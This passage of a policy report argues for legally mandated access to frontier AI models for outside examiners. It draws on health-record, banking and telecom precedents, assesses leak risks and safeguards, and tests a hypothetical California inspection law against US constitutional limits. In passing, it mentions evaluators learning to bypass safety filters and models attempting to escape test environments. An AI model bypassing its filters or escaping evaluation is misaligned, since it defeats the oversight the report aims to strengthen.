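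But the government had mainly paid hospitals to use electronic records, and exchange of records between hospitals was much less common. In 2015 only about 26% of hospitals could electronically find, send and receive patient information and add what they received to their own records. The programme's rules about exchange were easy to satisfy. At one stage, a hospital had to send an electronic summary for only 10% of the patients it transferred or referred elsewhere.

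Some of the difficulty was technical, since different companies' software stored the same information in different ways. But many people in the industry suspected deliberate obstruction. In a survey of organisations that help hospitals exchange records, half the respondents said software companies routinely blocked information, and a quarter said the same of hospitals. The respondents were interested parties, but both groups had a plausible motive. A hospital that shares records makes it easier for patients to go elsewhere, and a software company that exports data easily makes it easier for hospitals to buy a competitor's product. In the earlier decision model, the subsidies increased the reward for buying software but did little about the cost of sharing the records in it.

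Congress banned "information blocking" in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 and required certified health software to include APIs that work "without special effort". The ban took a long time to have any force.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| December 2016 | Congress passes the ban |
| May 2020 | The health department publishes detailed rules |
| April 2021 | Companies and hospitals must comply |
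| End of 2022 | Deadline for certified software to offer a standard API |
| September 2023 | Software developers and data exchanges can be fined up to $1 million per violation |
| July 2024 | Hospitals can lose part of their Medicare payments |

By late 2024 the government had received more than 1,000 complaints about possible blocking. In September 2025 the health department promised tougher enforcement, but it had not yet announced any fines under the ban.

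Exchange improved anyway. By 2023 about 70% of hospitals did all four things at least sometimes, compared with 26% in 2015. The ban can explain only part of the rise, because the figure had already reached about 41% in 2017, before the detailed rules existed. Fines on software companies began too late to explain much of it. The certification rules probably contributed more. A software company had to provide the standard API to keep its product certified, and hospitals needed certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. Hospitals therefore had a financial reason to insist on a compliant product even though regulators fined nobody.

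The main lesson for an AI access incentive is to pay for exactly what the government wants. Hospitals bought software but kept their records to themselves, and developers could similarly collect a reward for "undergoing an audit" without granting useful access. That would be harder if the benefit depended on a log export or a working test interface. The benefit would also have to be worth more than the secrecy the developer gives up, and the American government never found out how much it would have had to pay hospitals to share their records.

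### Bank accounts in Britain and the EU

In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that large, established banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. In February 2017 it ordered the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to let other firms connect to current accounts, with the customer's permission. A budgeting app could then show a customer's accounts at three banks together, or a lender could check her income without paper statements.

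The order also made the nine banks pay for a separate body to write a common technical standard, so an app developer could build one type of connection instead of nine. Several banks needed extra time after the January 2018 deadline, and the CMA did not declare the work complete at all nine until 2024. By mid-2025 the system had more than 15 million users.

The EU gave similar rights to authorised firms in its second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018. Banks must let these firms connect without a contract, so banks cannot use commercial negotiations to delay access. But the EU did not prescribe a single API standard, and banks built interfaces that differed in design and reliability. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, the EU agency for bank regulation, had to publish a list of practices that counted as obstacles to access, such as making customers prove their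 identity more often than necessary.

The comparison suggests that a right to connect is more useful when someone is also given the job of writing the standard and the money to do it. The UK's task was easier because it covered nine banks instead of thousands. Frontier AI is more like the British case, because only a few companies would have to agree on an interface.

### The American dispute over fees

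The United States has a rule on the same subject, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for it, cannot enforce it. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a detailed rule under this section that would have required banks to provide data through developer interfaces, free of charge, to third parties that customers had authorised.

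Bank trade groups sued the same day, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. A federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the largest banks' deadline of 1 April 2026 passed without effect. Mondaq's *Open Banking Regulation In 2026* (2026) reports that the court found the rule probably went beyond the CFPB's powers and was arbitrary. An appeal is on hold while the agency rewrites the rule. The injunction binds only the CFPB, so state officials might argue they can enforce the existing rule.

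In August 2025 the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) asked for comments on fees, security, privacy and who can act as a consumer's "representative". Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* notes that the statute mentions a consumer's agents, trustees and representatives. Banks dispute whether an ordinary app company is any of these. The agency sent a new proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reported on 4 November that the revision was still on the agency's agenda.

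Fees have attracted the most attention. Banks argue that the statute does not forbid them from recovering reasonable costs and that secure interfaces are expensive to run, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 "Open Banking" Proposal To OIRA For Review*. Financial technology companies reply that banks could use fees to drive out competitors. In 2025, before the dispute was settled, JPMorgan Chase told the companies that collect data for apps that it would start charging them, and Plaid, one of the largest, agreed to pay.

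The CFPB reportedly plans a compromise that would let banks charge after a certain number of free requests. An app's costs would depend heavily on the size of the free allowance and the price per request. An app that checks the balances of one million customers four times a day makes 1.46 billion requests a year. If the rule allowed one free request per customer per day, the app would pay for 1.095 billion of them. That would cost about $1.1 million a year at a tenth of a cent each, or $11 million at one cent each, which might be more than a free budgeting app could earn. Experts interviewed for *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) said that either the banks or the technology companies would probably sue, depending on the details.

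New York may act on its own through bills in the state legislature that would ban fees, cover more types of account and allow penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. According to Mondaq, a state ban on fees could conflict with banks' powers under federal law.

### Telephone lines at cost

Before 1996, most American households could get local telephone service from only one company. To offer a full service, a new competitor would have had to lay its own wires to every home. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the established companies to rent out parts of their networks separately, or "unbundled". A competitor could rent just the wire to a customer's home and connect it to its own switch, or rent both the wire and the established company's switch.

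The Act required prices based on cost, which could include a reasonable profit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose to base them on what an efficient new network would cost, not on what the company had actually spent. In simplified form, the calculation is

monthly price = (annual capital cost + annual running cost + share of overheads) / 12

Suppose an efficient company could install a line for $1,000 and use it for 20 years, and investors expect a return of 10%. The annual capital cost is then about $117. With running costs of $40 and overheads of $11, the price is about $14 a month. If the established company had spent $1,500 on the line, it would need about $19 a month to earn the same return, so it would lose about $5 a month on each line it rented out. Companies fought this pricing method in court until the Supreme Court upheld it in 2002.

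The Act also gave the largest local companies an incentive to open their networks. They could offer long-distance service to their own local customers only after showing that they had met a 14-item checklist. In New York, regulators had outside consultants send test orders through the established company's computer systems to check that a competitor could use them. The company won approval in December 1999, and by the end of 2003 the largest local companies had approval in every state where they needed it. Once a company had approval, it had much less reason to cooperate, so regulators also required it to pay competitors if service later deteriorated.

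Competitors' share of local phone lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to 18.5% at the end of 2004. The increase depended partly on an FCC requirement that incumbents rent out complete lines, since competitors rented many of their lines this way. The FCC ended that requirement in 2005 after a series of court defeats.

The main objection to cheap access was that it would discourage investment. Suppose a new network costs $100 million and has an even chance of earning $220 million or nothing. The expected income is $110 million, so a company would build it. Now suppose that competitors, who lose nothing if the network fails, can rent it if it succeeds, at a price that cuts the company's income to $150 million. The expected income falls to $75 million, so the company wouldn't build it.

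The evidence partly supports this objection. Michał Grajek and Lars-Hendrik Röller studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 European countries over a decade. They found that access rules discouraged investment by the established companies and by individual entrants, although entrants' total investment rose as their number grew. Mattia Nardotto, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven studied British broadband and found that unbundling did little in the long run to increase the number of households with a connection, but it made connections faster.

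These findings would matter if a government made AI developers rent their models to competitors at a regulated price. They matter much less for oversight, because an examiner that tests a model for a month does not take the developer's customers. The banking rules are also less relevant to oversight, because they require a bank to help companies that may take its most profitable business. Experience in these two industries probably overstates how strongly an AI developer would resist an examiner on commercial grounds, if the law stops the examiner from using the access to build a competing model. It is also little guide to a developer's fear of embarrassing findings, since a company that rents a telephone line is not looking for wrongdoing.

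### Writing an access duty for AI

X's acceptance rate is a good reason not to let a developer decide who qualifies. Vetting by a regulator avoids the conflict of interest, but Ireland's experience shows it can be slow when officials must approve every project. Open banking is quicker because a financial regulator authorises a firm once, and the firm can then connect to any covered bank whose customers agree. An AI regulator could similarly approve an examiner for a type of work, such as testing for biological risks, and let it start each new test after giving short notice. Individual approval would still make sense for an academic who wants one-time access to sensitive user logs.

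Examiners also need a legal standard for the quality of the interface. EU payment rules require a bank's dedicated interface to be as available and as fast as the one its own customers use. An equivalent AI rule would require the test API to run the same model as the public product, with the same filters and speed, unless the examiner asked for a different version. The regulator could check this through ordinary customer accounts, which would also expose the kind of omission researchers found on Instagram and TikTok.

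A dedicated channel has security benefits that ordinary accounts lack. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside AI agents log in to accounts with customers' passwords. According to the National Law Review, a bank cannot distinguish such an agent from the customer, so it can't set separate limits for the agent or record its actions separately. The banks still allowed, or were developing, connections that let outsiders read information without moving money. An AI developer could likewise give each examiner its own credentials, with permission to query a model but not to alter it. However, the developer would then know who was asking, which is another reason for the regulator to compare the answers with those from ordinary accounts.

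The case for charging an examiner the full commercial rate is weak, because answering its queries costs the developer less than customers pay. If a large agent test would cost $15,000 at the public price and the computing costs the developer $3,000, a rule limiting the charge to running costs would save the examiner $12,000. The free allowance that the CFPB is considering could work here too. Most bias tests would fit within a modest allowance, and examiners running very large experiments would pay for the hardware they used. The regulator would have to verify the developer's figures, because telephone companies and their competitors argued for years over what "cost" meant.

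Each of these regimes has to allow some refusals on security grounds, and a vague exception can defeat the whole duty. The American health rules list the permitted reasons for withholding data and attach conditions to each. PointClickCare, which makes record software for nursing homes, tested these exceptions when it blocked a competitor's automated software with puzzles that were practically impossible to solve. The company said it was protecting its systems, but in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped it from blocking the competitor this way. Under EU payment rules, a bank that refuses a firm access because of suspected fraud must report the refusal to its regulator. An AI law could list the permitted reasons for refusal with conditions on each, require developers to report refusals, and, like the DSA, require them to propose an alternative. A developer that thought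 it too dangerous to send out activations, for example, would have to report its objection and offer a way to study them on its own servers.

Slow enforcement has done the most damage in several of these cases. X's remedies came nearly three years after its duty to researchers began, and American regulators could not fine a software company for blocking health records until almost seven years after Congress banned the practice. An examiner with three weeks to test a model needs a decision in days. The Berlin ruling and the PointClickCare case both suggest giving examiners the right to go to court themselves rather than wait for an overworked regulator. But courts can also be slow, and a small nonprofit may not be able to afford a lawsuit against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Legislators could reduce the need for lawsuits by requiring a working interface in return for something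 the developer wants, such as permission to sell to the government, as they did with certified health software and long-distance calls.

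## Security, trade secrets and constitutional limits

Developers often cite security when they refuse access. This is a serious concern because a stolen model could end up with criminals or a hostile government. A second objection applies in the United States, where the Constitution limits the government's power to enter a company's premises, read its records and reveal its secrets. Both are strong objections to a carelessly drafted mandate, but careful drafting makes them much weaker.

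### What could leak, and through which access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, assessed the security risks of such access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and people from frontier developers, and rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

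The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google, a frontier developer with a stake in the subject, supported the project. The ratings cover only private evaluators and researchers, so they apply less directly to government inspectors.

| Leak | Access that raises the risk most | RUSI rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the weights | Reading the model's internals | High for model theft |
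| Copying the model through its outputs | Queries, especially with word probabilities | Medium for model theft |
| Exposure of personal data | Training data and usage logs | High for accidental exposure of training data; logs not rated |
| Disclosure of dangerous capabilities | Helpful-only versions, safety filters and test results | High for accidental exposure of test results |

Theft of the weights is the hardest breach to undo, because the thief can run the model without its safeguards and nobody can recall the copy. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Of the incidents Hurel and colleagues describe, this is the closest to a leak by an examiner, and it was possible because Meta let copies leave its control.

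Hurel and colleagues put weights and activations in the same category, which could mislead a legislator. An examiner can record activations through an API without ever holding the weights. A law could allow this kind of white-box work at much lower risk than sending out a copy of the weights. The law could start with access to the layer closest to the output, which provided most of the benefit in the lie detection experiments.

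An examiner can work directly with a model's weights without being able to remove them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the examiner's computer can send out only one gigabyte of results a day, extracting the whole model would take about five and a half years.

Someone can copy a model using only its outputs, without access to its internals. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its own models on outputs from OpenAI's, collected through large numbers of automated queries. Once a model is on sale, any customer can attempt this, so an examiner with an ordinary query allowance adds little risk. The risk is greater before release, or when the examiner gets raw reasoning text that customers never see.

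Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. Suppose a model's last hidden layer contains 8,000 numbers and its vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens. The model calculates a score for each token by multiplying those 8,000 numbers by a fixed table. At most 8,000 sets of scores can be mathematically independent, however many an examiner collects, so counting the independent sets reveals the size of the layer. A developer can make this harder by supplying probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

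Personal data raises a different problem because the people at risk are mostly the developer's users, who have no say in the negotiations over access. Chatbot logs may include medical questions and confidential business documents. An examiner of a hiring tool also needs sensitive data, such as applicants' race or disability, to compare error rates between groups.

An examiner's work can expose dangerous capabilities. If a helpful-only model explains how to culture a pathogen, the transcript is as hazardous as the model. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators with access to safety filters could learn how to bypass them, and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

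The risk that evaluators add depends partly on how many people already have access. Suppose 300 employees can reach the weights, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 25.9%. Adding six equally trustworthy evaluators would raise it to 26.4%. If each evaluator were ten times as likely to leak as an employee, perhaps because thieves found them easier targets, it would rise to about 30%.

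### Safeguards and what they cost the examiner

Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods other industries already use. Most of these methods slow the examiner's work or narrow its scope.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What the examiner loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted staff | Infiltration and careless handling | Experts who lack clearance or the right nationality |
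| On-site rooms | Copies leaving the building | Time, familiar equipment and easy second opinions |
| Isolated computers | Remote theft and bulk copying | Online tools and outside AI models |
| Staged access | A large loss from one bad decision | Time, and freedom to follow unexpected leads |
| Privacy-preserving queries | Exposure of individual records | Detail, especially about rare events |

Vetting can exclude people for reasons unrelated to their conduct. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by suspending access for every customer. A similar order during an evaluation would remove any foreign examiners and could put the developer in breach of an EU access order.

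On-site rooms and isolated computers are more practical if the developer supplies the tools that the examiner can't bring. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not have read their transcripts in the time available without a powerful AI model. A law that requires an isolated computer should therefore also require that it have enough computing power and a choice of analytical tools.

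Under staged access, an examiner starts with queries and gets deeper access only after explaining why it is necessary. This suits many bias audits, which may never need the second stage, but works poorly for a short test before release. If each new stage took five working days to approve, an examiner who had 20 working days and needed two more stages would spend half that time waiting. The examiner could avoid much of this delay by getting conditional approval for all the stages before the test begins.

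Privacy-preserving queries let an examiner learn about a set of records without reading them. One method, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer so that it reveals very little about any one person. For a simple count, the average size of the error is

average error = 1 / ε

where ε (epsilon) measures how much information the answer may reveal. With ε set at 0.1, the average error is 10. An examiner who asked how many conversations concerned self-harm might get 4,010 instead of 4,000, which hardly matters. An examiner who asked how many times a model had tried to escape its test environment might get 13 instead of 3, or a negative number. The method therefore works best for common harms and worst for the rare events that most worry frontier evaluators. Repeated questions also reveal more, so the developer or regulator has to limit their number.

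Other tools protect the model's secrets as well as the users'. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip in which software can run an examiner's test on a developer's model without showing either side the other's material. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, which would make it harder to swap answers during an audit. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient at large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

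Many of the remaining controls are ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and checks for evaluators' accounts left open. These put almost no burden on an examiner, and they matter because stolen credentials and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse.

Some of their other proposed controls could weaken an examination, such as logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions and restricting each API to a defined task. A developer that reviews the sessions can see which weaknesses the examiner is looking for, and a narrow API can stop the examiner from following up an unexpected finding. Their proposal also makes the developer solely responsible for all the technical controls. Under a mandate, an independent security officer could hold the logs instead, and the regulator could settle disputes about whether a restriction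 is necessary.

Neither Hurel and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues report a trial measuring how many leaks these safeguards prevented or how many problems they caused examiners to miss. Hurel and colleagues call for such data to refine their ratings. A regulator could collect it by recording security incidents, delays and refused requests in every examination, and by planting known faults in a test model to check whether examiners working under the restrictions find them.

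For now, the risk of leaks seems to be a much stronger objection to sending model weights to examiners than to letting examiners inspect the weights where they are stored. The objection hardly applies to interviews or to bias tests run through an ordinary API.

### An invented inspection law

The legal objection is easier to assess with a specific law in mind. Suppose California passes a Frontier Inspection Act with these provisions:

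- The Act covers every company that does business in California and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- A state agency places five private evaluators in each company's offices all year.
- The evaluators may enter any room, read any record and run any test on the weights, without notice.
- The state fines a company $1 million a day for refusing, starting at once.
- The evaluators may publish anything they learn, and the company must publish its own opinion of how dangerous each model is.

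This would give examiners excellent access for as long as it lasted. Developers would challenge it immediately and would probably win on several points.

### Searches without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. It restricts the government, not private companies, but courts would probably apply it to mandated access because the evaluators would enter on the state's authority.

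The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant or its equivalent to inspect the non-public parts of a business without consent. Bill Barlow, who owned an electrical and plumbing business, had turned away a federal workplace safety inspector because he had no warrant. The inspector had received no complaint about the business.

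Under the ruling, inspectors can get a warrant fairly easily. They need only show that they chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry, not that it has probably broken the law. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the business, so inspectors can return unannounced. According to NOAA's *Workplace Inspections*, safety inspectors now enter either with the employer's consent or with a warrant.

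The invented Act fits this ruling well in part, because it sends evaluators to every covered company and so prevents officials from using inspections to harass one they dislike. But the Act's references to "any room" and "any record" are far too broad. The Court said that defining a search's scope is particularly important where documents are involved. The Act should list the relevant records, such as test results, incident reports and compute logs, and leave out unrelated ones such as employees' medical files.

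The Court also said that an inspector needs no warrant to observe what the public can observe. By the same reasoning, a state official could probably test a chatbot through an ordinary customer account. Employees remain free to report what they see at work.

A developer could still lose its right to insist on a warrant if courts treated AI as a "closely regulated" industry. In November 1982 five police officers inspected Joseph Burger's car junkyard in Brooklyn without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The U.S. Supreme Court approved the search in *New York v. Burger* (1987) and set three conditions for searches of this kind:

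- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
- The law must give owners clear notice of inspections and limit their time, place and scope.

California could easily show a substantial interest in preventing catastrophes. It could also argue that searches must be unannounced because a developer can alter logs faster than a junkyard can hide a car. But the hypothetical Act fails the third condition because it barely limits when or where evaluators may search.

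It is doubtful that AI would even qualify as closely regulated. The New York law required junkyards to hold a licence and keep detailed records, and the state had supervised similar businesses for well over a century. The Court had already accepted, however, that a new industry can qualify, giving nuclear power as an example of one whose dangers might justify inspections from the start. But unlike nuclear operators, frontier developers generally do not need a licence.

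The Court has since been reluctant to extend the exception. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The police could immediately arrest a hotel operator who refused, according to the law firm Jaburg Wilk. The Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (2015) reported the Court's view that hotels, unlike closely regulated businesses, do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A state could more easily argue that frontier developers pose such a risk, but it would be unwise to rest its whole law on that argument.

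The main lesson of *Patel* for the Act is that a company should be able to object before it faces a penalty. Stanford Law School's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) suggests that this could work more like a subpoena than a warrant. The state would send a written demand, and a judge would get involved only if the company objected.

The revised Act could give a developer five working days to object and require a ruling within five more. Fines would start only if the developer disobeyed the ruling. The developer would have to preserve its logs in the meantime, and the agency could seek a warrant without notice if it suspected tampering. Outside evaluators often get only days to test a model before its release, so a dispute lasting ten working days could use up all their time. The agency should therefore make its routine demands well before testing begins.

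State constitutions can be stricter than the federal one. New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). Inspections in New York could therefore require prior review even if federal courts came to treat AI as a closely regulated industry, as they do junkyards.

### Entry as a taking of property

Even a reasonable search can raise a separate problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. A right to enter someone's premises can count as property.

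California once required farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year, according to AK Land Law. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was a taking. The Court said that the visits' narrow purpose and limited time made no difference (Gibson Dunn, 2021). According to JD Supra, the test is whether the government has taken property "for itself or someone else", so it would not help California if AI evaluators worked for private organisations.

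The farms had to admit organisers for up to 360 hours a year. An evaluator who works eight hours a day for 240 days spends 1,920 hours in a developer's offices. On time alone, the invented Act is more intrusive than the rule the Court rejected.

The state's best reply is that the evaluators are safety inspectors. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer feared that the ruling would endanger many existing inspections. His examples ranged from food inspections to preschool checks, according to Lewis & Clark Law School. Howe's *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access* reports Chief Justice John Roberts's reply that the government may require inspections as a condition of permits and licences. But Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works* (2021) agreed with Breyer that many common inspection programmes might be at risk.

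The invented Act offers developers no permit or other benefit, so it is hard to fit within Roberts's exception. California could add a licence to deploy frontier models and make inspections a condition of it. OnLabor's *Property Owners Win Big in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* explains that such a condition needs an "essential nexus" with the purpose of the regulation and "rough proportionality" to it. Inspecting a model's safeguards before granting the licence should meet the first requirement. Five permanent evaluators might be proportionate at a company with thousands of employees, but not at one with fifty.

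Alternatively, the state could pay the developer, since the Constitution allows takings for a public purpose if the owner receives fair compensation. If a desk in the developer's office rents for $1,500 a month, five desks would cost $90,000 a year, a small part of the cost of employing five evaluators. Remote access through a secure connection would avoid most of the physical entry, although the evaluators would see less of how the company works.

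### Trade secrets as property

Much of a developer's value lies in its trade secrets, which the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the government research data to register its pesticides, and it objected to a law that let officials disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

The result depended on when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed protection for information a company marked as a trade secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. From late 1978 the law specified how the government might use and disclose companies' data. A company that still applied to register a pesticide accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell it.

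Under this reasoning, the hypothetical Act would be expensive for the state because it lets evaluators publish anything. If an evaluator published a training method worth $5 billion to the developer, the developer could demand that sum from the state. Developers' claims could be especially strong for models they trained before the Act existed, when they had no reason to expect disclosure.

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, so it keeps most of its value if only a few evaluators see it and they may not reveal or reuse it. The Act could let evaluators publish safety findings while protecting weights, code and training methods, much as the EU requires its officials to protect trade secrets. A neutral official should decide disputed redactions, since developers could otherwise call any embarrassing result a secret. The Act could also apply only to models whose training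 starts after it takes effect.

A licence also helps here, but it can't justify every condition. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not avoid compensating farmers for taking part of their raisin crop by treating permission to sell the rest as a benefit. The Court contrasted raisins, a healthy snack, with Monsanto's dangerous pesticides. California would have to argue that a frontier model is more like a pesticide. That is plausible for a model that can help someone build a weapon, but much less so for a tool that sorts job applications.

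### Speech and state borders

Wiblin expects developers to argue that California's planned rules violate free speech, reach beyond the state's borders and deny them due process. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak as well as to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures under a fairly lenient test.

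Opinions are harder to compel. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could likewise object that the Act compels it to publish an opinion of how dangerous its models are.

Access for evaluators is probably safer than compulsory reports in this respect, because an evaluator who reads a log and writes a report gives their own opinion, not the developer's. The Act should therefore drop the required opinion and make the developer provide only existing records and specific facts, such as the date of a test.

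A demand for a helpful-only model could lead to a new dispute if the developer had to create the model. In 2016 Apple argued that an order to write software for unlocking a terrorist's iPhone would compel speech, but the government withdrew the case before the court decided. The Act could avoid this dispute in most cases by limiting demands to versions that the developer already has.

The Constitution also limits a state's power to regulate business in other states, but still leaves states room to regulate products sold within their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farms in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The law treated farms inside and outside California alike. On this reasoning, California could require an examination of any frontier model offered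 to Californians, wherever the developer trained it.

Ordering a company in Texas to admit Californian inspectors would be much riskier. California has no general authority to enter an office there, and the company might never have offered the model to anyone in California. The Act should regulate offices in California and models offered in the state. It could require developers elsewhere to choose between a visit and a remote examination as a condition of access to the Californian market. This would not cover models that a company uses only internally in another state, but a federal law could.

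### The Act redrafted

| Original provision | Main legal problem | Redraft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers every company that does business in California | Reach beyond the state | Covers offices in California and models offered there |
| Evaluators in the offices all year | Taking of property | Inspection as a condition of a deployment licence, or rent for the space |
| Any room and any record, without notice | Unreasonable search | Listed records and areas, with a warrant for surprise visits |
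| Immediate fines | No review before punishment | Fines only after a judge rules on any objection |
| Evaluators publish anything | Taking of trade secrets | Safety findings published, technical secrets protected |
| Company publishes its opinion of the danger | Compelled speech | Company supplies existing records and specific facts |

The licence provides the strongest legal basis for inspections but would be the hardest change to get through a legislature. It gives the state a way to require inspections without taking property and strengthens the case that developers have accepted them. It also gives officials the power to keep a product off the market, which many legislators who support audits might oppose. California could instead offer a smaller benefit, such as eligibility for state contracts or a stronger defence in court. A developer could then avoid inspection by declining the benefit,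 so the law would be less vulnerable to legal challenge but would not reach the companies that most wanted to keep examiners out.

The redraft could still lose in court, because none of these rulings concerned an AI developer and judges might treat months of access to weights differently from an afternoon's inspection of a junkyard. The legislature should make each part of the Act severable, so that a court could strike down one part and leave the rest in force. If a court struck down evaluators' permanent places in the office, for example, they would still have the right to request records and test models remotely.
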